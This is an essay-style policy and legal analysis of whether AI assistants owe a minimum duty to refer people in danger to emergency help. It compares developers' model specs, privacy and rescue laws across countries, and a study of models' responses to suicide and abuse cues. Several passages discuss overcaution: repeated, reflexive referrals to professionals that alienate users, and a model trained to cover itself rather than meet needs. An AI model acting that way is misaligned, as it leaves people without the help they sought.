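Treaties protecting the right to life bind states, so they don't offer a simple foundation for an assistant's duty, even though nearly every country has accepted one. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, governments must respect the right and protect it by law, including against private people and companies. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state can violate the right if its authorities knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

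A company that received the same information would not break the treaty by doing nothing. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should avoid harming people's rights and address harm they are involved in. The Principles are not legally binding, and they don't clearly require a company to rescue someone it has not endangered.

The right to life matters more as a reason for governments to legislate than as a duty that binds companies directly. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that it obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of human extinction, even though the size of that risk is uncertain. If that argument works for an uncertain catastrophe, it should be easier to argue that states must address the suicides and overdoses that assistants already encounter. Even then, a company would have a legal duty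 only after a legislature created one.

### What the developers' own rules require

For now, the minimum depends mostly on rules that developers write for their own models. Developers around the world have begun to publish such rules, with little independent guidance on how to write them (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*). The published rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differ most on whether a deployer can stop the model from helping in an emergency.

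Anthropic's rules come closest to this minimum duty. *Claude's Constitution* lists several things that Claude should do by default, regardless of a deployer's instructions. One is to refer users to relevant emergency services or provide basic safety information when the user's or anyone else's life is at risk, even if Claude can't go into more detail. Claude should also disregard instructions that would prevent users from getting help they urgently need.

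A deployer may still limit what Claude discusses. The constitution gives "Don't discuss emotionally difficult topics with people, even if requested" as an instruction Claude should simply follow. If a bank gave Claude that instruction and a customer wrote that he was about to kill himself over his debts, Claude could decline to talk through his feelings but should still give him a crisis line.

The constitution is slightly weaker than the minimum duty. It requires either a referral or safety information, but someone who has swallowed pills may need both. It also covers only Anthropic's mainline models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

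OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the deployer more control. It ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the "root" rules, which are mostly prohibitions. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, then instructions from deployers (whom the document calls developers), then those from users. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. That is sensible when the alternative is a dangerous action, but in an emergency inaction may put someone at risk.

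In the October 2025 version, OpenAI promised people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in ChatGPT and its other consumer products. It encouraged companies that build on its models to do the same but didn't require it. Deployers could explicitly override the default guidance on mental health, which included offering crisis resources "ideally tailored to the user's location". So an instruction never to mention hotlines could have stopped the model from giving one to a suicidal user, though an instruction to discuss only recipes might not have. OpenAI's separate usage policies also bind deployers, and laws like New York's apply whatever the model's rules permit.

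OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026 that the company had reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That could support helping a user's friend in another country who has never used the product.

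But the new values barely changed who can override what. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red-line principles unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same. The promise of safety-critical information belongs to the red-line section, so it still doesn't bind other companies' apps. Mowshowitz also found that the stated purpose of root rules now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law.

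OpenAI, like the common law, firmly prohibits harm and mostly leaves rescue to weaker rules. Anthropic's approach is closer to the French duty to rescue, though it requires only words from the assistant.

Google's 2024 policy guidelines for its Gemini app mainly list things the app should not produce, such as instructions for suicide and false information that could seriously endanger someone's health or safety. A false claim that an ambulance was coming would plainly break the rule on false information. But Google doesn't promise in the guidelines that Gemini will refer a user to emergency help. Gemini did so correctly in Hart's test, so a product can meet the minimum without a public commitment to it. The disadvantage for users is that Google could drop the behaviour without breaking a published promise.

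OpenAI's alerts to trusted contacts and parents go beyond the minimum. According to *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's May announcement, the company built Trusted Contact on its existing alerts for parents of teenagers. OpenAI cited expert guidance that social connection is one of the most important protections against suicide. Trusted Contact is a ChatGPT feature, so users of another company's app built on the same model don't get it automatically.

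| Rules or feature | Level of response | Can a deployer switch it off? | Does it vary by country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | 1 or 2 | No | The duty doesn't, but the emergency service should |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | 1 and 2 | Yes, for much of the mental-health guidance | Crisis resources should ideally suit the user's location |
| OpenAI's Trusted Contact and parent alerts | 4 | Only ChatGPT has them | A trusted contact must be 19 in South Korea and 18 elsewhere |
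| Google's Gemini guidelines | Bans on harmful content, with no promised referral | They cover Google's own app | No country-specific duty |

### Whether assistants keep to the minimum

Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. The most detailed recent test is the November 2026 study by Peart and colleagues. Most models in the study responded far less well to hints of distress spread over a conversation. Every model received the same scripted messages, such as requests for help replying to a friend or cooking with pasta and an egg. The nine scenarios covered depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, each at three strengths.

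The five hints appeared either together in the user's 21st message or one at a time in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. A control version had no hints. The researchers ran each condition 100 times on three models and 30 times on the other three, which cost more, and graded the reply to message 21.

The grading scale had five steps: no acknowledgement, empathy only, gently suggesting support, firmly telling the user to seek it, and putting safety before the task. Two mental health support workers independently chose the response they would expect in each case. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the lower of the two choices in the other three.

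| Model | Suggested support, hints together | Suggested support, hints spread out | Met the workers' standard, hints together | Met the workers' standard, hints spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 91% | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 71% | 59% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 100% | 68% | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 57% | 26% | 4% |
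| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 31% | 41% | 3% |

For the universal minimum, the first two columns of figures matter more than the last two. No single hint amounted to a crisis, so the support workers were often asking for more than the minimum requires. When the hints appeared together, nearly every reply suggested some kind of support. But a suggestion to "talk to someone" is weaker than an emergency number, so these figures don't show that the models would have met the minimum in a real emergency.

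The models may differ partly because their rules differ. Peart and colleagues point out that Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information a user would want, while under OpenAI's December 2025 Spec the model was never to override what the user had asked for. They caution that they can't tell from their data whether the rules caused the differences, and suggest testing one model under each kind of instruction and comparing the results.

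The study has two weaknesses that matter here. First, the researchers tested the models without a system prompt, so ChatGPT and other finished products, which add instructions and safety software, might do better. According to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson Gaby Raila had claimed that ChatGPT recognises indirect signs of risk. The study neither confirms nor refutes this for the app. Second, a Claude model graded the replies, including those of the two Claude models, which did best. One of the researchers scored 80 replies separately, and those scores closely matched the model's, so a strong bias towards the Claude models is unlikely.

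Evidence on openly stated danger is more encouraging. In an earlier study that Peart and colleagues summarise, the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. Even at the higher rate, if 1.2 million people a week explicitly expressed suicidal thoughts to a service, about 47,000 of them would get a poor answer.

Assistants therefore seem to meet the minimum duty most of the time when a user states the danger plainly, but much less reliably when the user only hints at it. These tests mostly concern mental health, so they give little idea of how well assistants handle a stroke or a house fire, or how they respond when a deployer has told them to discuss only recipes.

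### Whether the minimum is too thin

Some people in danger can't use a phone number. A man having a stroke may be unable to speak, a child may not know her address, and a woman whose violent husband is in the next room may not dare to call. An unconscious user needs somebody else to raise the alarm. Under the minimum duty, the assistant has to offer these people only words, while French law would often require a bystander in its position to do more.

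The argument for the minimum would no longer hold if levels 4 and 5 were added to remedy this. Human review is expensive, and many alerts would be false. Privacy laws in some countries restrict what a company may disclose. People who agree that one should help a drowning child disagree about sending the police to an adult who has asked to be left alone. Each of the higher levels would need its own argument, and the answer would probably differ between countries.

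A stronger version of the objection is that companies will treat the minimum as all they owe. This couldn't happen in China, where the law already demands more, but it could easily happen in Texas, where a company might cite the minimum when a grieving family asks why nobody called for help. A developer can reduce that risk by publishing the minimum separately from its policies on human review and emergency contacts, so that meeting the minimum doesn't look like meeting all of them.

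The minimum also sets a low bar for the quality of the reply. OpenAI describes a model that tells a suicidal user it is not a therapist, encourages him to find one and supplies a hotline. That reply would arguably satisfy the minimum, but OpenAI classes it as a violation because its guidance asks for an empathetic response. Developers should aim for the better response. But there is some case for holding every deployer to a standard that an outsider can check in a minute, by confirming that the reply gave a number, that the number worked and that the service could reach the person in danger.

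### Whether it imposes one culture's ethics

A few companies, mostly American, would be writing a moral rule for the whole world. OpenAI has worried about this kind of power. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if OpenAI's models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

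The objection is strong against a long list of values but much weaker against this rule, which leaves users free to ignore the advice and doesn't prescribe how they should live. In the comparison of Indians and Americans, the Americans recognised fewer duties to help, and the minimum includes only duties that both groups accepted. An Indian critic could more reasonably complain that the minimum requires too little. Leaving the decision to deployers would also be a moral choice, because the developer would be allowing a recipe app to ignore a dying user.

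Culture matters more in recognising danger. In a simulation study that Peart and colleagues describe, users revealed suicide risk through culturally specific signs, such as buying charcoal or planning a visit to Aokigahara, a Japanese forest known for suicides. GPT-4o mini referred to the risk in 5.6% of its responses, GPT-4o in 8.3% and GPT-5 in 41.7%. Those models are old and the trend is good, but the same rule will protect some people better than others if the model mainly recognises the ways Americans express despair. A model can also miss bodily complaints, which an ethnographer in South India found were an important way for women there to communicate distress.

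Local norms can also work against the person in danger. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's updated rules include a default on following relevant social norms. This default can help an assistant choose a respectful tone, but in a community where people expect a beaten wife to keep the matter within the family, it could lead the assistant not to mention outside help. The minimum duty has to take priority then. The assistant can still respect her judgement about whether to call, since she knows better than it does whether calling is safe.

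### Whether repeated referrals drive users away

Peart and colleagues cite a British poll of people who used chatbots for their mental health. 24% said one reason was long waits for support, and 24% said one reason was discomfort with talking to friends or family. A user who has spent a year on a waiting list may find "please see a professional" insulting, and may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts if the chatbot gives the same reply every time.

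Research on human helpers makes this believable. Peart and colleagues cite interviews in which women said they gave up seeking help for domestic abuse after a doctor responded dismissively. They also cite an experiment in which people who thought a virtual interviewer was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing personal matters than people who thought a human controlled it. If people tell a machine things they hide from a doctor, a reply that makes them stop talking loses information that perhaps nobody else has.

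Developers also have a technical reason for caution. Askell and Carlsmith warn against training a model to always recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this isn't in the person's interest. They fear the model would generalise from the rule and come to care more about covering itself than about meeting the user's needs. If they are right, a badly designed safety rule could make a model less caring even in conversations unrelated to safety.

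These are good arguments against referring everyone who sounds sad. The minimum applies only when a life may be at risk, and it doesn't require the assistant to repeat the referral in every reply or end the conversation. In its 2025 guidance, OpenAI told the model never to change or quit a conversation about mental health. A sensible policy would be to give the number once, continue the conversation, and repeat the number if the danger increases or the user seems to have missed it. Users could be allowed to turn off general suggestions of therapy, but not the emergency referral.

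That policy would still annoy some people who have lived with suicidal thoughts for years and know the hotline by heart. For them, asking whether tonight is different may be more useful than giving the number again. But a model that avoids annoying users may wait too long. Peart and colleagues recommend testing models on harmless remarks, such as a mention of a single late night, to check that better detection doesn't lead to needless interruptions. They graded single replies to a scripted user who couldn't walk away, so their study doesn't show how often real users leave after a second or third referral. A developer could find out by varying how often the assistant repeats the number and asking users who agree to take part whether they called, kept talking or gave up.

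## What to do when the rules conflict

Rules about rescue can conflict in three ways:

1. One law requires help and another is silent. France obliges bystanders to help a stranger in danger, and Texas doesn't.
2. One law requires disclosure and another forbids it. If a user in Lyon threatens to kill a colleague, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to give the French authorities all the relevant information it has. An American privacy statute may forbid an American company to send the user's messages to a foreign police force.
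3. The help that a law requires would itself endanger the person. China requires companion apps to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user attempts suicide. For some teenagers, the guardian's violence is the reason for the attempt.

If one law requires help and the others neither require nor forbid it, a company can comply with them all by helping. The other two conflicts are harder, because obeying one law means breaking another or hurting the person in danger.

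### True and false conflicts

In the 1950s and 1960s, the American law professor Brainerd Currie argued that a court faced with two different laws should ask what purpose each law serves. A state has an interest in a case if applying its law would serve that law's purpose. He called a conflict "false" if only one state has an interest, in which case the court should apply that state's law, and "true" if both do.

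Suppose the student's friend in Lyon dies, and the family sues the Californian developer in California. Texas doesn't require people to rescue strangers, but the family isn't suing anyone there, so the difference between French and Texan law is a false conflict. The difference between French and Californian law is a true conflict, because the French rule protects people in danger in France, while the Californian rule protects people and companies in California from liability for doing nothing.

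In a true conflict, Californian courts ask which state's interest would suffer more if they applied the other state's law. The state's highest court adopted this method in *Bernhard v. Harrah's Club* (1976). A Nevada casino that advertised in California served two Californians until they were drunk, and on the way home they hit a motorcyclist in California. Californian law made bars liable for such accidents, but Nevada law didn't. The court applied Californian law because applying Nevada's would have cut much of California's protection for people on its roads. Nevada lost little, since it already prohibited serving drunk customers.

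The same court's later decisions don't clearly favour either side in the family's case. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), brokers in Georgia secretly recorded calls with clients in California, which Georgia allowed but California didn't. The court applied Californian law to future calls, partly because the brokers could obey it without breaking any Georgian rule. The developer could likewise obey French rescue law without breaking Californian law. But in *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), a Californian who had breathed in asbestos in Oklahoma decades earlier lost his case under Oklahoma's time limit, because the court gave great weight to a state's power to regulate what happens inside its borders. The developer would rely on *McCann*, arguing that its staff acted, or failed to act, in California.

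*Kearney* is the closer case because the conduct and the injury happened in different places, as they would here. But the *Kearney* court was protecting its own residents, and it may be less willing to impose a French duty on a Californian company.

British Columbia chose to sue under Californian law in the Tumbler Ridge suits, which makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that applying that law would harm the province's interests.

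A company needs to know whether one course of action will satisfy every law that might apply, which is a simpler question than a court has to answer. When no course of action does, the most common reason is privacy law.

### Vital interests under the GDPR

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers companies established in the EU, wherever their users are. The Irish deployer must therefore follow it even when its user is in Texas. The regulation also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

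Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company needs one of six grounds to use personal data or pass it on. One is that the company has to comply with a legal obligation under EU or member state law, so an Irish company could rely on Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, but not on a Canadian or Chinese reporting duty. Another is that the use is necessary to protect the "vital interests" of the person the data describes or of someone else.

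Vital interests go beyond survival. According to lawyer Thomas Helbing's commentary, *Vital Interests (Article 6(1)(d) GDPR)*, a serious enough connection to someone's health is sufficient. But the use of personal data must be necessary. Under *Vital interests*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, a company can't rely on this ground if it could reasonably protect the person in a less intrusive way. If the student is willing to call an ambulance, the deployer may not need to disclose anything.

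Article 9 is stricter about health data, which would include the fact that somebody has taken an overdose. It forbids using such data unless an exception applies. One exception covers vital interests, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. Under the ICO's guidance, a company can't use this exception for someone who is capable of consenting, even if that person refuses.

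A company that calls an ambulance for an unconscious woman in Lyon is legally safe. Its legal position is weaker if she is awake and has begged everyone not to call, but it could still argue that a person who has just swallowed a large dose of sedatives is in no state to give or refuse consent.

The EU's Court of Justice limited the vital-interests ground in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook combining its users' data from different sources. It held that a social network can't use the protection of life to justify such processing "absolutely and in a purely abstract and preventive manner". A chatbot company can probably rely on vital interests to help one user in an emergency, but it would need another ground for scanning every conversation in case somebody is suicidal.

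The court also held that a private company can't normally treat helping the police prevent crime as a legitimate interest of its own, although it may share data when legally obliged to. A company that reports more threats than EU law requires therefore takes a legal risk, unless it can show that a particular person's life depended on the report.

### Facebook's suicide detection in Europe

Facebook has dealt with European privacy law on this question since 2017. That November, Rosen (2017) announced in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* that the company was extending its suicide-detection software beyond the United States. The software searched posts and live videos for signs of suicidal thoughts, including comments from friends such as "Are you ok?" Reviewers looked at what it found and could alert emergency services. In the previous month, first responders had made more than 100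 checks on people because of the software.

The expansion left out the EU. Fortune (2017) reported that Rosen attributed this to "sensitivities" he declined to discuss. In early 2019, Facebook approached Ireland's data protection regulator, its lead regulator in the EU, about expanding the tool, according to the Irish news site The Journal.

In November 2020 Facebook switched on part of the system in the EU. The software could now make suicidal posts less visible, or delete them if it rated them very likely to break the rules, but it couldn't send them to reviewers. Mosseri (2020) wrote in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* that this limit made it harder to connect people with emergency services. In the United States, the software had found more than 80% of the accounts that the company referred to local organisations and emergency services between August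 and October that year.

This compromise was odd because Europeans' posts were deleted without the human review that might have brought the writers help, and deletion also kept their friends from seeing the posts.

The company introduced the full system in Britain in April 2022, after talking to the health ministry and the data protection regulator, the ICO. British posts then went to reviewers who could call the emergency services, while posts from the EU still didn't. The regulators' views and the company's own caution probably mattered more than the wording of the law, because Britain had kept a nearly identical version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

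Meta, formerly Facebook, has since described the system's reach only in general terms. Its *Suicide prevention* says the company can use the technology to get help to people "in many countries".

Alerts that families sign up for have reached Europe more easily. Instagram notifies parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searches for terms about suicide or self-harm. Meta extended the alerts to the EU, Brazil and India in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Meta expands AI-powered teen safety protections across its platforms*.

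In July, Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced similar alerts for conversations with the company's assistant, Meta AI. The alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta plans to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. A person reviews each flagged conversation before an alert goes out, according to the American television programme Good Morning America.

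Meta is also building a way to contact first responders when a conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide. It made more than 19,000 emergency referrals from Facebook and Instagram in the previous year. Contacting responders would be a level 5 response for suicidal users, which OpenAI said in 2025 it was not offering. To launch the feature in the EU, Meta would need regulators to accept human review, which they had not accepted for Facebook posts as of 2022.

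### The Stored Communications Act

American federal law gives companies more freedom to disclose in an emergency. The main statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*. It forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages from knowingly revealing their contents.

Under the Act's emergency exception, a company "may divulge" messages to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. The exception covers suicidal users as well as threats to others. But "may" means that the company doesn't break the Act by staying silent.

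The Act defines a governmental entity as an American federal, state or local body, so the exception lets a company disclose messages to the FBI but not to the ambulance service in Lyon. It doesn't cover relatives or friends either, so a company would generally need the user's consent before disclosing messages to them. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature avoids this problem because users agree to it in advance.

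The Act has looser rules for account records, such as a name and address. It restricts giving them to American authorities but not to foreign ones. A company could therefore find it easier to give a French ambulance service an address than to explain why someone should go there. That difficulty may be one reason OpenAI reported the Brazilian farmer to the FBI rather than the Brazilian police.

In 2018 Congress recognised that companies face "potential conflicting legal obligations" when a foreign government orders them to produce data that American law protects. It added an exception to that protection for orders from countries that have a suitable agreement with the United States. The exception doesn't help a company that wants to volunteer information about an overdose, because no government has ordered the disclosure.

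Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it protects both users' prompts and the model's replies. For more than 20 years, courts have treated data passing between a person and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. She also cites a warrant for ChatGPT data that a Homeland Security agent requested under the Act, but concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template.

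However, part of the Act's ban may not apply to many AI companies. That part protects messages only if the company holds them solely to store or process them for the customer and has no authority to read them for other purposes. These companies' terms let them use conversations to improve their models.

On 3 December 2026, Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI had cited the Act as a reason to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs sealed, according to The Canadian Press. The finding concerns what OpenAI proved in a dispute over sealing the logs, so another court could still decide that the Act covers chatbots.

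OpenAI would have little excuse for not reporting the shooter, whether or not the Act covers ChatGPT. If the Act doesn't cover it, the Act never prevented the company from telling the Canadian police. If it does, the emergency exception would have let OpenAI tell the FBI, as long as its staff believed the danger was urgent.

### Four ways to decide

A company could follow the strictest rule that might apply. This works well where a law doesn't address the question, because nobody can accuse the company of helping too little. The main objection is that there may be no single strictest rule. French rescue law is strict about helping, and Article 9 of the GDPR is strict about keeping health data private, so this approach doesn't tell a company which to follow when they conflict.

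The company could follow the law of the place where the person in danger is. That law governs the ambulance crew and, under Rome II, usually the family's claim as well. But at least 25 countries criminalize attempted suicide, so this approach can require the company to follow a law that punishes the person it is trying to save.

A third approach is to weigh the states' interests, as California courts do. This gives weight to every government's reasons, but a company can't predict the result. In *Kearney*, the court refused to award damages for past calls because the brokers could reasonably have relied on Georgia law. An assistant can't work out the answer during a medical emergency if a securities firm with lawyers couldn't be expected to know it in advance.

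The fourth approach is to layer the rules:

1. The assistant gives the universal minimum everywhere, which is basic safety information and a referral to help that can reach the person.
2. Above that minimum, the company uses local facts and carries out the legal duties that apply to it.
3. Neither takes a step that would foreseeably leave the person in danger worse off, even if a local law calls for it.

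The best objection to layering is that the third part lets a company choose which laws to obey. A company that doesn't want to pay for reviewers could claim that police visits are dangerous and never report anything. That would be harder if the company published its exceptions and recorded its reasons, but a government that disagrees could still prosecute the company's local staff.

### The student and her friend

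The student from Montréal is in Texas, and her friend in Lyon has taken an overdose and begged her not to call anyone. Different laws are relevant to each of the four parties.

| Party | Rescue law | Privacy law |
|---|---|---|
| The student, in Texas | No general duty in Texas; Québec's duty probably doesn't follow her there | The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal activity |
| The friend, in Lyon | French law protects her | The GDPR protects data about her that the deployer holds |
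| The deployer, in Ireland | No general duty in Ireland; the French offence may reach it, but it has a defence under EU law | The GDPR |
| The developer, in California | No general duty in California; the French offence may reach it | The Stored Communications Act, if it covers chatbots |

France could in theory prosecute even the student if her friend is a French citizen, because the French Penal Code covers offences that carry a prison sentence when the victim is French, even if they happen abroad. Prosecution is very unlikely, but she can avoid the risk by getting help.

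At level 1, all four approaches give the same answer. The assistant should tell the student to keep her friend talking, to find out what she took and when, and to tell her not to make herself vomit. French law favours this help, and the laws in the other places allow it.

The approaches also agree on level 2, where local facts matter more. The student needs the full number of the ambulance control room in Lyon, or a neighbour of her friend's who can dial 15, the French medical emergency number. The assistant should also urge her to break her promise. The GDPR doesn't apply to her private calls, so she can tell the ambulance service everything she knows, which the companies may not be able to do.

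No law in the table requires level 3. A company that followed the strictest rule anywhere might copy Canada's Bill C-34 and interrupt the conversation, but the student may be the only person who knows about the overdose. Under the layered approach, the company could connect her to a trained person if one is available, and the assistant would keep answering her until then.

Level 4 fails because the friend has no account and has named no contact, so the company has no one to tell under any approach. The assistant can still suggest that the student ring her friend's flatmate or parents.

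The approaches differ at level 5, which is possible only if a staff member has read the conversation and the student has given her friend's address.

- *Strictest rule.* If the friend is unconscious, the staff should call. If she is awake and refusing, French rescue law and the GDPR point in different directions, and the company gets no answer.
- *Law of the friend's location.* French rescue law favours a call, but the GDPR also applies in France, so her refusal raises the same problem.
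- *Weighing interests.* France has a stronger interest in saving a woman in Lyon than Ireland or California has in sparing a company a phone call. After *McCann*, though, a company can't be sure that a Californian court would agree. An Irish court wouldn't weigh interests in this way at all, because it would use Rome II.
- *Layering.* The student should make the call if she will. If she refuses or stops replying, the deployer's staff should ring the ambulance service in Lyon, give the address and the drug, and leave out the student's name unless the crew needs it.

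Under the layered approach, the staff may still be unsure whether the friend is well enough to refuse help, but they should call unless they have good reason to think that she understands the danger. If they wrongly decide that she is too ill to refuse, the company may face a privacy complaint, but she may die if they wrongly decide that she is well enough.

If the developer's staff saw the conversation, the Stored Communications Act might stop them from describing the message to a French ambulance service. They could probably alert the deployer, which is their customer and already holds the conversation.

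### If the friend is in Dhaka

Suppose the friend is in Dhaka instead. Attempted suicide is a crime in Bangladesh, punishable by up to a year in prison. The police run the call centre for the country's emergency number, 999, so even a request for an ambulance goes through them.

Applying the strictest rule doesn't help here, because the strictest law might be the one that punishes her. Following the law where she is would lead the company to see her as an offender, and weighing interests would count Bangladesh's interest in punishing her as a reason to report her.

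Under the layered approach, only the local facts change at levels 1 and 2. The assistant should tell the student to get her friend to the nearest hospital with an emergency department, by private ambulance or with a neighbour's help if that is as quick as calling 999. If calling 999 is the only way to get help to her friend in time, the assistant should give that number despite the risk of prosecution.

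So the third part of the rule can ban a step that carries a risk of arrest only if the step would leave her worse off than she would be without it. That allows a police-run ambulance when nothing else will arrive in time. It rules out a separate report to the police about her attempt, which would add the risk of prosecution without getting her to hospital any sooner.

At level 5, the GDPR restricts sending personal data outside the EU, but its exception for vital interests would let the deployer's staff ring a hospital in Dhaka if the friend can't consent. The larger problem is that a reviewer in Dublin is unlikely to know which hospital in Dhaka has an ambulance free, or whether its doctors report overdoses to the police. The student can ring her friend's neighbours and may well get help to her friend faster.

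### If the friend threatens somebody else

Now suppose the friend is in Lyon and in good health, but has told the student that she will kill her former husband in Grenoble on Friday. The former husband is the person in danger, and neither he nor the friend has used the app.

The minimum still applies. The assistant should urge the student to contact the French police and, if she can do it safely, to warn the person in danger. Handing her over to a crisis counsellor wouldn't protect him, and he hasn't named an emergency contact.

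At level 5, the four approaches mostly agree. If the deployer is a hosting service and its staff have read the message, Article 18 requires the deployer to tell the French authorities promptly. That duty is also a ground for disclosure under the GDPR, so the deployer doesn't need the friend's consent. French law, the law of the place where the former husband is, also favors disclosure, and neither Ireland nor California has much interest in keeping the threat secret.

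The disclosure laws conflict again if the app belongs to an American company that serves Europe directly. Article 18 would require the company to send the information to France, while the Stored Communications Act, if it covers chatbots, might forbid it to include the student's messages. The student could resolve this by agreeing to the disclosure, so the company should ask her. It could also tell the FBI at once under the emergency exception, but that alone wouldn't satisfy Article 18.

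American law might not require a report. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Here the company would have a weaker argument about knowledge, because the student has named the target and the day, but a stronger one about duty, because the dangerous person isn't its user.

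This version also shows that the third part of the layered rule has to specify whom it protects. A police report will foreseeably harm the friend, who may go to prison. If the rule protected her and her former husband equally, it would block almost every report of a planned murder, so it should protect only the person in danger. That is harder to accept in a country where the police torture suspects. There, the company should consider warning the target directly, if the law allows it.

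The friend may also be innocent. The company has only the student's word for the threat, and she may have misunderstood a joke or be angry with her friend. Staff should read the whole conversation before they report the threat, and tell the police the information is second-hand.
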